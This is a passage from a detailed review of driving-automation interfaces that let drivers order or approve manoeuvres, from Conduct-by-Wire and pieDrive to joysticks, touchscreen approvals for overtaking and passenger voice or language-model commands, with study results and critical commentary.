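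Gaze data from 34 of the drivers showed no significant difference in how long they looked at the road, the interior mirror and the traffic signs, but they looked at the input device significantly more. Schreiber concluded that drivers interacted with the system and did not withdraw completely from driving. This is encouraging, but looking at the road does not prove that someone is ready to take over. The extra glances at the screen were a clear weakness, and the group later developed a touchpad interface called pieDrive partly to reduce them.

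All 41 participants filled in questionnaires. On the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, Conduct-by-Wire averaged 75.4 and ordinary driving 70.1, but the difference was not significant. Most participants correctly answered questions about the system and its limits, but they did worse on functions they had rarely used during the test. This matters for safety if drivers need those functions when something goes wrong.

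Participants liked the system in principle and found it easy to use, but some said they would use it only to a limited extent or not at all. To find out when people would want it, the Darmstadt group interviewed 20 people in two focus groups and then surveyed 118 people online. They mostly wanted it for routine trips such as commuting and for when they were tired or distracted, for example when driving home from a party at night, although a tired driver is poorly suited to supervising the car.

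### What orders cannot express

A driver may want to do something that isn't in the catalogue, such as steer around a pothole or edge forward at a blind junction until the road is visible. The parameters help in some cases. An offset to the left gives a better view past a lorry, and a longer time gap leaves room for a car joining the motorway. But changing a setting is slower and less precise than moving the wheel slightly, and moving the wheel switches the system off.

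Designers could add more manoeuvres, but drivers would take longer to search a longer menu. The method Hakuli and colleagues used might not identify the right ones to add, because it detects journeys the car cannot complete, and a car that drives through the pothole still completes its journey. Designers could also keep a control for continuous adjustments alongside the orders, as H-Mode does with its stick in Loose Rein.

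Ordinary controls also have limits. Franz notes that if the car has to interpret steering as an order, turning the wheel to the right could mean either a lane change or a turn. *Maneuver-based Driving for Intervention in Autonomous Cars* (2020) adds that steering wheels and pedals were not designed for entering complex requests, such as stopping at the next car park. A command can convey such requests more fully than a steering movement.

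Weiss and Gerdes of Stanford University make a related criticism in *Follow My Lead* (2023). They acknowledge that systems such as Conduct-by-Wire make clear which manoeuvre the driver wants, but object that drivers give input only now and then, and so may drop out of the loop.

Their alternative borrows from partner dancing, in which one dancer leads and the other infers the next move from small cues. The car continuously plans several manoeuvres in parallel, for example staying behind a slower vehicle and passing it. It compares these plans with how the driver is steering, accelerating and braking, and selects the one that fits best. A penalty for rapid changes keeps it from switching back and forth between plans, and using the indicator makes it easier to select a manoeuvre on that side.

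The driver and car then carry out the manoeuvre together. They share the steering haptically, and the guidance stiffens as danger increases. With the pedals, the software instead blends the driver's input with its own plan, without any force the driver can feel.

Weiss and Gerdes tested the system in a real car on a test track, with virtual traffic on a display. In one run, the driver came up behind a slow vehicle and tried to pass without indicating. The driver had to turn the wheel left a couple of times, against resistance, before the software detected the intention to pass. On the next attempt the driver indicated first, and smaller movements were enough. When an oncoming vehicle approached during the pass, the system steered firmly away from it and adjusted the speed.

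This design lets the driver adjust a manoeuvre while it is happening, for instance by leaving a little more room when passing. But it offers even fewer manoeuvres than Conduct-by-Wire. In the overtaking test, these were keeping the lane, following and passing. A driver who swerved around a pothole would probably feel the wheel pull back towards the planned path, because the software has no manoeuvre for avoiding potholes. The driver's intention is also more ambiguous when the software has to infer it than when the driver presses a button.

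The Stanford tests were demonstrations without a comparison group, so they don't show that drivers stay more attentive this way. Schreiber's gaze data partly support Conduct-by-Wire, but they cover only a single session in a simulator.

The Stanford objection matters less if the driver never has to take over. *Maneuver-based Driving for Intervention in Autonomous Cars* proposes manoeuvre commands for people in fully autonomous cars, who might want to overtake a truck that is blocking the view or stop for a meal. They can safely read between commands because the car doesn't need them to drive.

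## Touch display, touchpad and joypad: how drivers enter a manoeuvre

A steering wheel and pedals let a driver adjust steering and speed continuously, but a driver who orders manoeuvres has to pick one from a short list. The usual controls are poorly suited to that. For example, turning the wheel to the right could mean either a lane change or a right turn.

Engineers have tried touchscreens, touchpads, joysticks and touch-sensitive steering wheels. In a 2014 dissertation, Franz compared three interfaces for Conduct-by-Wire in three rounds of simulator experiments at Darmstadt.

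### What the device has to do

Physical buttons are poorly suited to choosing manoeuvres because the options change with the road. A button on the left would have to trigger a lane change on the motorway and a turn at a crossroads, or else do nothing for long stretches. Franz wanted each input to have exactly one effect, which ruled this out. Voice commands would get in the way of talking to passengers, and software at the time struggled with background noise and other voices. Speech recognition has improved since then, but the car would still have to tell commands from conversation.

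The 30 requirements for the first round came from expert workshops, design guidelines and technical standards. The table shows those that mattered most for choosing a device.

| Requirement | Limit |
|---|---|
| Length of a single glance at the device | Under 1.5 seconds |
| Number of glances at the device | Same as with ordinary controls |
| Distribution of gaze between road, mirrors and so on | Same as with ordinary controls |
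| Orders the car misses | Under 2% of inputs |
| Orders the car mistakes for a different one | None |
| Acknowledgement of an order | Within 0.25 seconds |
| Time to learn the whole system | 10 minutes at most |

Some of these limits have a firmer basis than others. The 1.5 seconds comes from a guideline for in-car devices, and a car doing 130 km/h covers 54 metres in that time. The 2% comes from the error rate people accept from speech recognition. Franz considered a missed order harmless in itself, because the Conduct-by-Wire car avoids collisions on its own. The ten minutes was an assumption.

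The two requirements to match ordinary driving are the strictest. They exist because a driver using Conduct-by-Wire may have to take over the steering at any moment, and so needs to watch the road about as closely as someone who is already steering.

### Three ways to order a lane change

Suppose the driver behind the lorry near Limburg wants to move to the left lane.

The *touch display* is in the middle of the steering wheel and is the one from Schreiber's earlier test. It has nine symbols in three rows. The top row is for turning left, going straight on and turning right, and the middle row is for changing lane or following the road. The bottom row is for parking, stopping at a chosen point and pulling over. To change lane to the left, the driver looks down, finds the symbol and presses it.

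With *gesture recognition*, the driver draws on a touchpad in the right armrest. Each gesture copies the path the car should follow, so a lane change is an S-shaped stroke and a turn is an arc. The shape distinguishes a lane change from a turn in the same direction. Gestures with several fingers change the settings; for example, moving two fingers sideways shifts the car within its lane. The driver can draw anywhere on the pad and at any speed. Symbols in the head-up display show the available gestures, so the driver doesn't have to memorise them.

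Franz developed the third interface, *pieDrive*, after the first round of tests, to combine the strengths of the other two. The head-up display shows a semicircular menu with one slice for each available manoeuvre. The slices are arranged by direction on the road, so a right turn is further to the right than a lane change to the right. When the driver puts a finger on the armrest touchpad, an invisible copy of the menu forms around it. To change lanes to the left, for example, the driver slides the finger into the matching slice, which lights up, and a dashed line on the road ahead previews the path. The driver then lifts the finger to order the manoeuvre, or returns it to the starting point before lifting it to cancel.

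The pieDrive software only has to check which slice the finger is in, which is much simpler than recognising a shape. The preview also lets the driver notice a mistake before the car moves, whereas a driver who draws a gesture learns only afterwards how the system has classified it.

### Glances or errors on the motorway

In the first round, 29 people with an average age of 27 drove 18 kilometres of simulated motorway three times, once each with the touch display, gestures and ordinary controls. Before each drive they read an explanation and practised for four kilometres. In the second round, 50 people drove the same route with the touch display, gestures and pieDrive, but not with ordinary controls. Franz could analyse the gaze of only 15 drivers in the first round and 22 in the second.

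| Round and device | Share of gaze on the device | Glances at the device per drive | Longest glance | Missed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, ordinary controls | 0.1% | 0.5 | 2 s | Not applicable |
| First, touch display | 7.4% | 37.5 | 14 s | None |
| First, gestures | 0.3% | 3.5 | 2 s | 27% |
| Second, touch display | 10.5% | 60.8 | 26 s | None |
| Second, gestures | 0.8% | 4.5 | 8 s | 25.4% |
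| Second, pieDrive | 0.5% | 3.5 | 3 s | 21.9% |

The touch display recorded every order correctly but failed the glance requirements by a wide margin. In the first round, nearly one glance in five at the display lasted longer than 1.5 seconds, or almost seven such glances per driver. The longest lasted 14 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels about 500 metres.

Drivers seldom looked at the pad when using gestures, but the car missed 27% of their inputs and once mistook a lane change to the right for one to the left. The 27% somewhat overstates how many orders failed, because it includes gestures that an impatient driver repeated just after the car had accepted the first one. The home-made optical pad detected a finger only if the driver pressed slightly, and it often lost contact halfway through a stroke. Drivers tended to look at the pad after a failed input.

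Drivers found the touch display easier to give orders with but more distracting. When asked to choose, 14 preferred the touch display and 15 preferred gestures. *Comparison of two human-machine interfaces for cooperative maneuver-based driving*, a paper on this experiment, therefore left open which device was better.

The first round also revealed a problem unrelated to the input device. The car did not indicate when it was using its ten seconds to wait for a gap, and several drivers misunderstood which manoeuvre was active. In the second round, a red line therefore appeared along the edge of the lane while the car waited, and began to blink after seven seconds.

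The new head-up display also drew the car's planned path on the road as an arrow. The tip marked where the car would stop if it braked gently, about 325 metres ahead at 130 km/h. When the car was following another vehicle, the tip became a line just short of that vehicle's bumper, so a supervising driver could see whether the car had detected it.

### Why better hardware was not enough

Two of the improvements for the second round did less than Franz had hoped. An iPad replaced the optical touchpad, but the share of missed gestures fell only from 27% to 25.4%, a difference that was not significant. The head-up display now showed everything drivers had read from the touch display, so they needed to look down only to press a symbol. But they looked down more often than the first group had. The comparison is rough because the two groups consisted of different people, but it suggests that drivers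 look down mainly to find and press the symbols, probably because a flat screen has no edges for the finger to feel.

With pieDrive, the car failed to register about one input in five. Some drivers slid their finger straight to the left or right, along the lower edge of the semicircle, where the manoeuvre slices met the cancel area. The contact point jumped between the two areas, and the command could be lost as the finger lifted. If each attempt failed independently, about one command in 20 would fail twice in a row.

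Drivers hardly seemed to mind pieDrive's errors. They rated it as robust against errors as the touch display, which had made none, and gave it 7.6 points out of 10 overall, compared with 6.1 for the touch display and 5.9 for gestures. Franz suspects that drivers' general liking for pieDrive influenced how reliable they thought it was. If so, questionnaires are a poor way to measure how often an input device fails.

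Franz gave gaze priority over errors, because the driver must be able to take over and a missed order does not make the car crash. This is reasonable, but the gaze figures make the two touchpad interfaces look better than they are. With pieDrive, drivers spent 17.5% of the time looking at the menu and settings in the head-up display, compared with 11.4% for the touch display. Adding glances at the device itself gives 18% for pieDrive and 22% for the touch display. So pieDrive mostly moved the reading to the head-up display rather than reducing it. This is still an improvement, because a driver reading a head-up display may notice brake lights behind the menu, which is hardly possible when looking down at the steering wheel.

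A few drivers also looked at the touchpad for longer than 1.5 seconds, once for eight seconds. Franz treated these glances as statistical outliers and counted the limit as met. For safety, though, rare long glances may matter more than the average, because a driver can fail to notice a braking car during a single long glance.

### From the motorway into town

At a junction in Gründau-Lieblos, a town in Hesse, drivers can leave a single lane in four directions: left, half left, half right and right. To offer all four, a touch display would need smaller symbols or a submenu, either of which would probably lead to longer glances. Gestures for "right" and "half right" would look so similar that the software would confuse them more often. pieDrive only needs extra slices in its menu. Franz therefore dropped the other two interfaces and developed only pieDrive for towns and country roads.

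Manoeuvres at such junctions are also hard to name. A driver approaching Gründau-Lieblos from another side might call one exit "sharp left" and the next "half left", while the car's software labels the first "left". If the driver then orders a left turn, the software may select a different road from the one the driver meant. pieDrive shows a preview of the path, so the driver can choose by looking at it and ignore the name.

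Drivers also have to be able to enter an order quickly enough for town traffic. The car has to detect the whole junction before it can offer any manoeuvres. Franz assumed a sensor range of 100 metres and a junction up to 60 metres long, which leaves the driver 40 metres to give an order, or 2.9 seconds at 50 km/h.

In the third round, 20 people with an average age of 23 drove on four days, spaced a week apart. They used both pieDrive and ordinary controls, on a route of about 30 minutes and another of about 90 minutes, each with town, country and motorway sections. Signs showed the way, and drivers using pieDrive had to order a particular manoeuvre to follow them at 9 points on the short route and 14 on the long one.

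By then Franz had fixed the recognition problems by replacing the iPad software and extending the slices downwards, so that a finger sliding sideways stayed inside them. The system recognised every input correctly. Drivers took an average of 1.05 seconds to enter a manoeuvre on the first drive and 0.78 seconds on the last. Where signs required drivers to enter a manoeuvre, only one entry took longer than 2.9 seconds, and that car was travelling slowly enough to make the turn anyway.

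Even so, drivers took the wrong road far more often with pieDrive. Over three comparable drives, they went wrong at 55 of roughly 640 such points, compared with 5 when they used ordinary controls. In 47 of the 55 cases, they had given no order.

The likely reason is how the car behaves when the driver gives no command. At the first of these points, for example, the signs pointed straight on, but the car turned right unless the driver entered a different command. An ordinary car goes straight on when the driver leaves the wheel alone. Franz suspects that the written instructions had not made clear which path the car would take by default, and suggests that a better head-up display could help.

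The mistakes fell from an average of two per driver on the first drive to 0.2 on the last, although by then drivers also knew the route. They had no practice drive, and five of the nine points on the short route were in the town where it began. Many of the early mistakes may therefore have happened within the ten minutes that Franz allowed for learning, which a new owner of such a car would spend in real traffic.

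### Where drivers looked after three weeks

The gaze data from the third round, which cover 14 drivers, are less encouraging. On the first drive with pieDrive, they looked at the road or the head-up display 93.4% of the time, not significantly less than the 95.2% with ordinary controls. On the last drive, the figures were 88.4% and 96.2%, a significant difference. With pieDrive, the share of time spent looking at the surroundings roughly doubled between the first and last drives, from 4.3% to 9.1%, though drivers varied widely.

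Franz thinks some drivers may have been withdrawing from the driving task, but could not settle the question. Drivers looked at the mirrors more with pieDrive than with ordinary controls on both the first and the last drive, which is some evidence against this. The change is still worrying because it appeared only with repeated use, so a single-session experiment, like most of those on H-Mode and Conduct-by-Wire, would have missed it.

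Franz concluded that pieDrive did not meet the requirement to leave drivers' distribution of gaze unchanged, despite writing in the English abstract that it met all the requirements. On the last day, drivers still rated pieDrive as more distracting and less intuitive than ordinary controls.

Franz did not study safety, workload or transitions in the dissertation. Glances therefore have to serve as a proxy for safety, but they cannot show whether a driver using pieDrive would brake in time for an obstacle the car had missed. Franz also did not test how a driver with one hand on the armrest would take back the steering.

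### Gestures on the steering wheel

Drivers can keep their hands near the steering if they make the gestures on the wheel itself. Herzberger, Usai and colleagues tested this in Vorreiter, a German project that built on the horse metaphor (*Biologically Inspired Automotive User Interfaces for Partially and Highly Automated Maneuver Gestures*, 2022). The supplier Valeo made a steering wheel with touch-sensitive zones and a row of lights that gave the driver feedback.

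The researchers compared *swipe* gestures, in which the driver strokes the wheel lightly, with *push and twist* gestures, in which the driver applies force to it, much as a rider might pull on a rein. Both sets have only four basic directions: forwards, backwards, left and right. The software chooses the manoeuvre that fits the direction and the situation, and a gesture in the opposite direction cancels it.

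Franz distinguished a right turn from a lane change to the right by giving each manoeuvre its own input, while the Vorreiter team let the traffic situation determine what an input means. The Vorreiter approach gives drivers less to learn, and on a motorway an input usually has only one sensible meaning. But when a free lane and a side road both lie to the right, the input is ambiguous, and the driver depends on the software to interpret it correctly.

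The 26 participants, aged 19 to 64, drove in a static simulator. Each tried manual driving and both sets of gestures, at Level 2 and at Level 3 or 4, in sessions of about four hours. They drove with each system once without an explanation and once after hearing one. In every condition, they resolved more than 75% of the situations as intended, for example by making the turn they wanted. This figure can't be compared directly with the error rates at Darmstadt, because a driver could make several attempts in one situation.

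Most of the problems occurred at Level 2, where drivers had to keep at least one hand on the wheel. The software sometimes registered the resting hand as part of a two-handed swipe and carried out a manoeuvre the driver had not intended. This happened mainly with forward and backward swipes.

Push and twist gestures could also fail in a way that was harder to notice. At Level 2, turning the wheel still steered the car directly. If a driver twisted it too gently, the force stayed below the threshold for an order, and the car drifted slowly into the next lane under manual steering. Herzberger and colleagues describe this as a usability problem, but it could also lead to a control deficit, because the driver may believe that the automation is changing lanes and will straighten the car at the end, when the software has registered no order.

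At Level 3 or 4, the driver's steering movements no longer affected the car directly, so this could not happen. Participants preferred pushing and twisting to swiping at both levels of automation, and at Level 3 or 4 they also preferred it to driving manually.

### A joystick for orders and distances

Siebert, Radtke and colleagues (2019), in *Adjustable automation and manoeuvre control in automated driving*, used a control that drivers can operate by feel. They fitted a flat 3D-printed handle to the base of a flight-simulator joystick and mounted it between the front seats. It moved 3.5 centimetres in each direction, and light springs returned it to the centre. Unlike the active sidesticks in H-Mode, it could not give the driver information through force.

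The 42 participants, mostly students in their early twenties, drove in a simulator under three conditions: manually, with full automation they could only watch, and with automation they could direct with the joystick. Recorded messages told them when to change lane or overtake. The researchers told them that the car recognised different joystick movements, but in fact any movement started the manoeuvre planned for that situation, and some participants may have noticed this. The experiment measured how having such a control made people feel, but it could not measure input errors because nobody could enter a wrong command.

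| Statement, rated on a five-point scale | Manual | Joystick | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was always in control of the situation." | 3.48 | 2.50 | 1.52 |
| "I felt that I could always intervene in time." | 3.62 | 2.29 | 1.76 |
| "If an accident happens I am responsible." | 3.45 | 3.14 | 2.12 |

With the joystick, participants felt more in control and more responsible than with full automation. Their sense of responsibility did not differ significantly from manual driving. But they did not feel significantly more able to intervene in time than when they could only watch.

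Siebert and colleagues welcome this combination, because drivers took responsibility without mistaking the joystick for an emergency control. But it seems hard to reconcile with the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability, since the participants felt nearly as responsible as someone steering yet doubted that they could prevent an accident. A manufacturer could make drivers feel responsible for the car simply by giving them a joystick. The ratings come from a simulator in which nobody could get hurt, and the researchers expect that people might judge their responsibility quite differently on a real road.

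Participants also used the joystick to set the distance to the vehicle ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds, while Conduct-by-Wire offered only four settings, half a second apart. With the finer control, participants chose significantly shorter gaps than when driving manually. The researchers explain that drivers who brake a little too hard with the pedal end up with a large gap and have no reason to close it, whereas the joystick let them approach the limit of what felt comfortable. An input device can therefore change how people drive as well as how easily they give commands. A gap that feels comfortable may still be too short for a driver who has to take over suddenly.

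A joypad, the two-handed controller of a games console, has a smaller stick of this kind for the thumb. In the dissertation's outlook, Franz shows the one on Nintendo's GameCube controller, along with the rotary knobs and touchpads that Mercedes and Audi already used for other functions. A thumb stick would suit pieDrive's menu well, since each direction could select a slice. Unlike a flat touchpad, it also springs back to a centre that the thumb can feel.

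### What each device costs

The touch display is the easiest to learn. In the second round at Darmstadt, drivers rated it 5.5 out of 6 for ease of learning, compared with 5.4 for pieDrive and 4.9 for gestures. Its drawback is the time drivers spend looking at it. A 14-second glance is dangerous in a Level 2 car, where the driver has to supervise, but harmless in a Level 4 car on a suitable road. There, a touchscreen that always registers commands correctly may be the best choice.

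Gestures require few glances but are the least reliable of the Darmstadt interfaces, and adding manoeuvres makes the gestures harder to tell apart and remember. Once revised, pieDrive needed few glances and made no recognition errors, but drivers still had to learn when they were expected to enter a command. They would have to learn this with a joystick too. Siebert and colleagues removed the need by announcing every manoeuvre, so their results do not show how often people would have used the joystick unprompted.

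A car can also combine several devices. *A multimodal human-machine interface enabling situation-adaptive control inputs for highly automated vehicles* (2017) describes a simulator experiment in which drivers could order manoeuvres by touchscreen, hand gesture or a haptic control. Drivers had a lower workload and made fewer input errors with all three than with only one. The touchscreen suited orders that involve a place, and the haptic control suited urgent ones.

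This division makes sense. Choosing a parking space involves pointing at a place on the screen, and the driver can usually stop to look. A stick is better for overtaking, because a gap in the left lane may close while the driver is still searching the screen for the right symbol. But drivers have more to learn with several devices, and designers need a rule for conflicting orders, such as when a passenger taps a car park on the screen just as the driver pushes the stick to overtake.

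## Asking the driver to approve a manoeuvre the car cannot judge alone

With pieDrive or a joystick, the driver decides when to order a manoeuvre. The car can also propose one that it can steer but cannot judge to be safe. Researchers at Ulm University studied this in a driving simulator, mostly on country roads where a slow vehicle ahead blocks the car's sensors. They had Level 4 and 5 cars in mind, so the driver may be busy with something else and only has to help for a few seconds.

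### Overtaking with the driver's permission

The version that Walch, Woide and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperative Overtaking*, tested works as follows.

1. The car is travelling at 100 km/h when it comes up behind a vehicle doing 70 km/h. It slows down and follows 18 metres behind, a gap of just under a second.
2. A touchscreen in the centre console interrupts whatever the driver was doing on it and asks, "Would you like to overtake?"
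3. The driver checks the oncoming lane and the mirrors, then approves by touching a button. If the driver does nothing, the car stays where it is.
4. The car indicates and moves out, which takes two to three seconds. Its sensors see further past the slow vehicle as it does so. Until it reaches the other lane, the driver or the car can cancel, and the car then returns to its own lane. If the car cancels, it overrides the driver's approval, plays a sound and announces, "Cancel, contraflow!"
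5. Once in the oncoming lane, the car has a clear view. It plays another sound and finishes overtaking without the driver.

After a cancellation, the question appears again.

The main advantage over a full handover is that nothing bad happens if the driver doesn't respond. After an unanswered takeover request, as in HAVEit, the car eventually has to stop. After an unanswered approval request, the driver only loses time, about two and a half minutes for every ten kilometres spent behind the slow vehicle. The driver also doesn't have to get used to steering again, and the car can often undo a wrong approval.

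The exchange resembles Geyer's gates for Conduct-by-Wire, where the car suggests continuing and the driver confirms. But a Conduct-by-Wire driver has to watch the traffic all the time, while the Ulm driver may have been looking at a screen until the question appeared. The Ulm driver then has to judge a gap in oncoming traffic at short notice, which is one of the harder judgements in ordinary driving.

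### One tap, two taps or a wait

An earlier study, *Touch Screen Maneuver Approval Mechanisms for Highly Automated Vehicles* (Walch, Baumann and colleagues, 2017), examined how to prevent mistaken approvals. Eighteen people played a quiz on a tablet while the car drove. The car asked them for help with passing a slow car, passing a stationary car and joining a priority road at a T-junction. Each participant met all three situations with each of three interface versions, giving 54 situations per version.

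| Version | What the driver does to overtake | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|
| One tap | Taps "overtake now" | 4 |
| Countdown | Waits 3.5 to 6 seconds until the same button becomes active | 2 |
| Confirmation | Taps "plan overtaking", then "lane free" | 0 |

Two of the six wrong approvals ended in head-on collisions, which this prototype had no safety functions to prevent. In two others the car finished overtaking just in time, and in the last two, both at the T-junction, the driver cancelled the manoeuvre. None of the six happened on a participant's first run with a version, so unfamiliarity does not explain them.

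The confirmation version looks safest because none of the six errors occurred with it, but six is very few. If each error had been equally likely with any version, there would still have been a 9% chance of this result. The advantage is still plausible, because tapping "lane free" requires the driver to make a statement about the road, whereas a countdown only makes the driver wait.

Workload and usability ratings hardly differed between the versions, despite the extra confirmation step. Fifteen of the 18 participants found one tap the most self-explanatory, but participants most often chose the confirmation version as suitable for overtaking. After 79% of the situations, they said they would not have preferred to do the manoeuvre by hand.

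### Holding the button down

A driver can also approve a lane change by keeping a finger on the on-screen button until the car has changed lane, and cancel by lifting it. Some carmakers use the same principle for remote-controlled parking. In *Click or Hold*, Walch, Mühl and colleagues (2018) expected drivers to cancel faster this way than by finding and pressing a cancel button. They also expected that keeping a finger on the screen would remind drivers they were still involved.

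The 16 participants in that study rated both methods highly, with average usability scores of 91.6 out of 100 for clicking and 84.5 for holding. Fourteen of them did not want to overtake manually with either method. These results cover only the part of the experiment in which the lane was always clear, so they don't measure mistakes.

The 2019 experiment did test mistakes. Its 32 participants, aged 24 on average, had to remember a sequence of letters on the touchscreen while the car drove. In the first 12 overtaking manoeuvres, no oncoming car was in sight when the approval request appeared, and participants typically approved after 2.4 seconds. Then, without warning, the request appeared with another car approaching at 100 km/h from 246 metres away. Half of the participants used the click version for this run and half used the hold version.

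| What happened | Click | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Driver waited until the oncoming car had passed | 4 | 4 |
| Driver approved too early but cancelled, then waited | 1 | 3 |
| Car had to cancel once | 5 | 8 |
| Car had to cancel twice | 6 | 1 |

So three quarters of the drivers approved at least once with a car coming towards them, and in 20 of the 32 runs the automation had to step in. On average it did so when the oncoming car was 75 metres away. At a combined speed of 170 km/h, the two cars would have met 1.6 seconds later.

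Walch and colleagues recommend holding because drivers cancelled sooner with it, 0.12 seconds after approving, compared with 2.04 seconds for clicking. The oncoming car was 164 metres away when drivers cancelled by holding, compared with 92 metres for clicking. But these medians come from only five cancellations with holding and three with clicking, and people normally need longer than 0.12 seconds to react to something they see. The researchers had already discarded four other cancellations with holding because the touchscreen had probably lost contact with the finger. Those came after about 0.15 seconds, with no oncoming car present. Some of the remaining five may have had the same cause.

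One participant described letting go by reflex when startled by the oncoming car, and thought that a second click would have come to mind far too late. Holding has an advantage here because letting go sends the car back to its lane, so a startled reaction is likely to be the safe one, unlike with H-Mode's grip sensors.

A pothole could also shake the finger off the button. Walch and colleagues suggest moving the button to where the driver's arm is supported, or ignoring very short releases, although that would lose some of the speed that makes holding attractive.

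### Why so many drivers approved too early

The eye-tracking data only partly support the obvious explanation, that the drivers didn't look. After the question appeared, participants mostly looked at the road ahead and neglected what was behind them. When there was oncoming traffic, only 6 of 27 drivers with usable data glanced at the rear-view mirror before approving, even though a car was following that might have been about to overtake.

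Participants gave wrong approvals partly because they couldn't see enough of the oncoming lane. The researchers had chosen the short gap to the slow vehicle to provoke such errors, and several participants complained about it. The error rate is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen in a better-designed car. But a driver who cannot see the oncoming lane can wait, and in this case the other car would have passed after about five seconds.

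Some drivers probably relied on the car to catch their mistakes. One admitted clicking the button too thoughtlessly. Another tried approving and then cancelling to get a better view of the road. Walch and colleagues also suspect that some approved repeatedly until the car accepted, which would fit the seven runs in which the car had to cancel twice. One participant's trust in the system rose "substantially" after the car stepped in.

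Asking for approval creates a new risk that neither the car nor the driver judges the gap. The car asks because it cannot do so itself, and the driver says yes because the car will cancel if the gap is too small. The division of responsibility makes this worse, since the 2017 prototype told drivers that they were responsible if they chose to overtake. A driver who cannot see past a van is a poor person to hold responsible under the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability.

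Walch and colleagues propose that the car monitor the driver's eyes and reject an approval from someone who hasn't checked the traffic. This would catch drivers who neglect the mirror, but it would probably have done less to prevent the wrong approvals in their experiment, because most of the drivers who gave them seem to have been looking in the right direction.

None of the Ulm experiments compared collisions among drivers who approved manoeuvres with collisions among drivers who overtook manually after a takeover request. The experiments support the claim that people like approving manoeuvres and can do it easily, but not that approval is safer than a handover.

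### A better view and a better question

Another recommendation from 2019 was to ask earlier and to let the car move towards the middle of the road, as human drivers do to see past a lorry. In *Should I stay or Should I go?*, Pichen, Figalová and Baumann (2022) let the driver control this movement. Their car asked at a distance of 45 metres. Before answering, the driver could shift the car sideways within its lane, using a slider on the touchscreen or the steering wheel, which signalled the edges of the lane by touch.

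The 27 participants used this function in 83% of the situations, and more often when the van ahead blocked more of the view. They accepted 97.7% of the requests to overtake. Five of the roughly 475 approvals, or about one in 95, ended in a collision or forced an oncoming car to slow down. Pichen and colleagues regard such errors as rare. The errors were far less frequent than in the 2019 experiment, though that experiment placed an oncoming car in front of every driver. But a commuter on a busy country road might approve 95 overtaking manoeuvres in a few months.

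Drivers took an average of 6.9 seconds to approve with the steering wheel and indicator lever, and spent 97% of that time looking at the road. With the touchscreen they took 14.3 seconds and looked at the road for 77% of the time. This agrees with Franz's findings on the touch display in Conduct-by-Wire. Even so, 15 of the 27 drivers preferred the on-screen button for the approval itself, partly because the indicator already has another meaning.

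The wording of the question may matter too. "Would you like to overtake?" asks what the driver wants, but the car needs the driver to judge whether the oncoming lane is free. The Ulm overtaking studies didn't compare this wording with a question about the lane, but *ORIAS* (Colley, Askari and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar contrast with road signs that the car could not recognise. In one version the driver identified the sign, and in the other the driver told the car what to do, such as slow down.

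Twenty people each dealt with eight signs in both versions. On average, they gave an acceptable answer for 7.3 signs when identifying them and 6.8 when choosing an action. They found identifying signs less mentally demanding and trusted that version more, but felt more powerful when choosing the action. With signs, then, people did better when they supplied the missing fact and left the decision to the car. Overtaking is harder to split this way because whether a lane is "free" depends on how long the manoeuvre will take, which the car can estimate better than the driver.

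Colley and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which the car showed a picture of an object it couldn't classify. Of the 28 participants, 25 said they looked only at the picture, not at the scene outside. They did poorly when the answer depended on the surroundings, as with traffic lights. Drivers who are shown the car's camera image may therefore add little to the information the car already has.

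### When the passenger makes the request

A passenger in a car that needs no driver may still want to change what the car is doing. *Strong Together* (2020) describes an experiment in which 24 people sat in a simulated car that was too cautious. It waited 30 seconds at a pedestrian crossing for someone who did not intend to cross, and it waited for a large gap before turning left. Participants could press "Go" or "Stop", have a short on-screen dialogue with the car, or take over the driving. The car still would not enter a gap that was too small.

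Participants who pressed "Go" got past the crossing in 13 seconds, about as fast as when driving manually (14 seconds) and much faster than with the dialogue (24 seconds). They felt far more autonomous with the buttons than when they could only watch, but less so than when they drove. One complained that the buttons gave only an illusion of control. The complaint has some merit because the car made the final decision on safety, but the buttons did let participants stop waiting, which was what they wanted.

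*Maneuver-based Driving for Intervention in Autonomous Cars* adds a practical reason for letting people command whole manoeuvres in such cars. People who rarely intervene will be out of practice with a steering wheel and may not be facing forwards, so speech suits them better than a control they would have to reach for.

In *User-Defined Voice and Mid-Air Gesture Commands* (Detjen, Faltaous and colleagues, 2019), 20 people sat in a parked Tesla and watched a film of an automated drive. When a symbol for a manoeuvre appeared, they gave whatever command seemed natural, once by voice and once with a gesture in the air. Fourteen of the 20 preferred speaking.

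Spoken commands lasted 0.88 seconds on average and gestures 2.76 seconds. The comparison is somewhat biased towards speech, because the researchers timed a synthetic voice saying English translations of the German commands, and because some participants held a gesture until the manoeuvre was over. Neither figure includes the time the car would need to recognise the command. If a passenger travelling at 100 km/h decides to take a motorway exit 100 metres ahead, the command, its recognition and the car's response must all fit into 3.6 seconds.

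People also shortened their commands, and many said only "right" for both a turn and a lane change. A free lane and a side street can lie on the same side, so the car cannot always tell which manoeuvre the passenger means. The Vorreiter steering wheel has the same problem. Detjen and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they argue that the car can tell from the situation because the two manoeuvres are never possible at once.

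Language models can handle much looser requests. In *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a model interprets an instruction based on the surrounding traffic and turns it into a sequence of driving behaviours for other software to carry out. The system in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead reduces every request to "drive faster", "drive more carefully" or "stop", and asks the passenger to confirm before the car acts. If a passenger says "I'm late", the system might ask, "You want me to drive faster, is this correct?"

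This confirmation only establishes what the passenger meant. In the Ulm studies, the driver's "yes" was supposed to give the car information about the road. Here it doesn't, so the car must be able to judge for itself whether driving faster is safe.

Tests of such systems often measure the software rather than its users. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), researchers spoke 30 commands to a laptop and compared how four language models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, translated them into actions. They scored each model by its agreement with a simple keyword rule, but did not treat agreement as proof that the action was correct.

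*ChatGPT on the Road* (2025) does have data from drivers, who could talk to an assistant by first saying "Hey, CARA". Their requests to control the car concerned things like the air conditioning, but they also asked for driving advice, and one asked whether it was possible to overtake the vehicle ahead. This reverses the roles in the Ulm work, where the car asks the driver to judge. An assistant that answers such a question needs information about what the car's sensors can and cannot detect, or the driver may pull out because of a well-worded guess.

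### Do questions keep a driver attentive?

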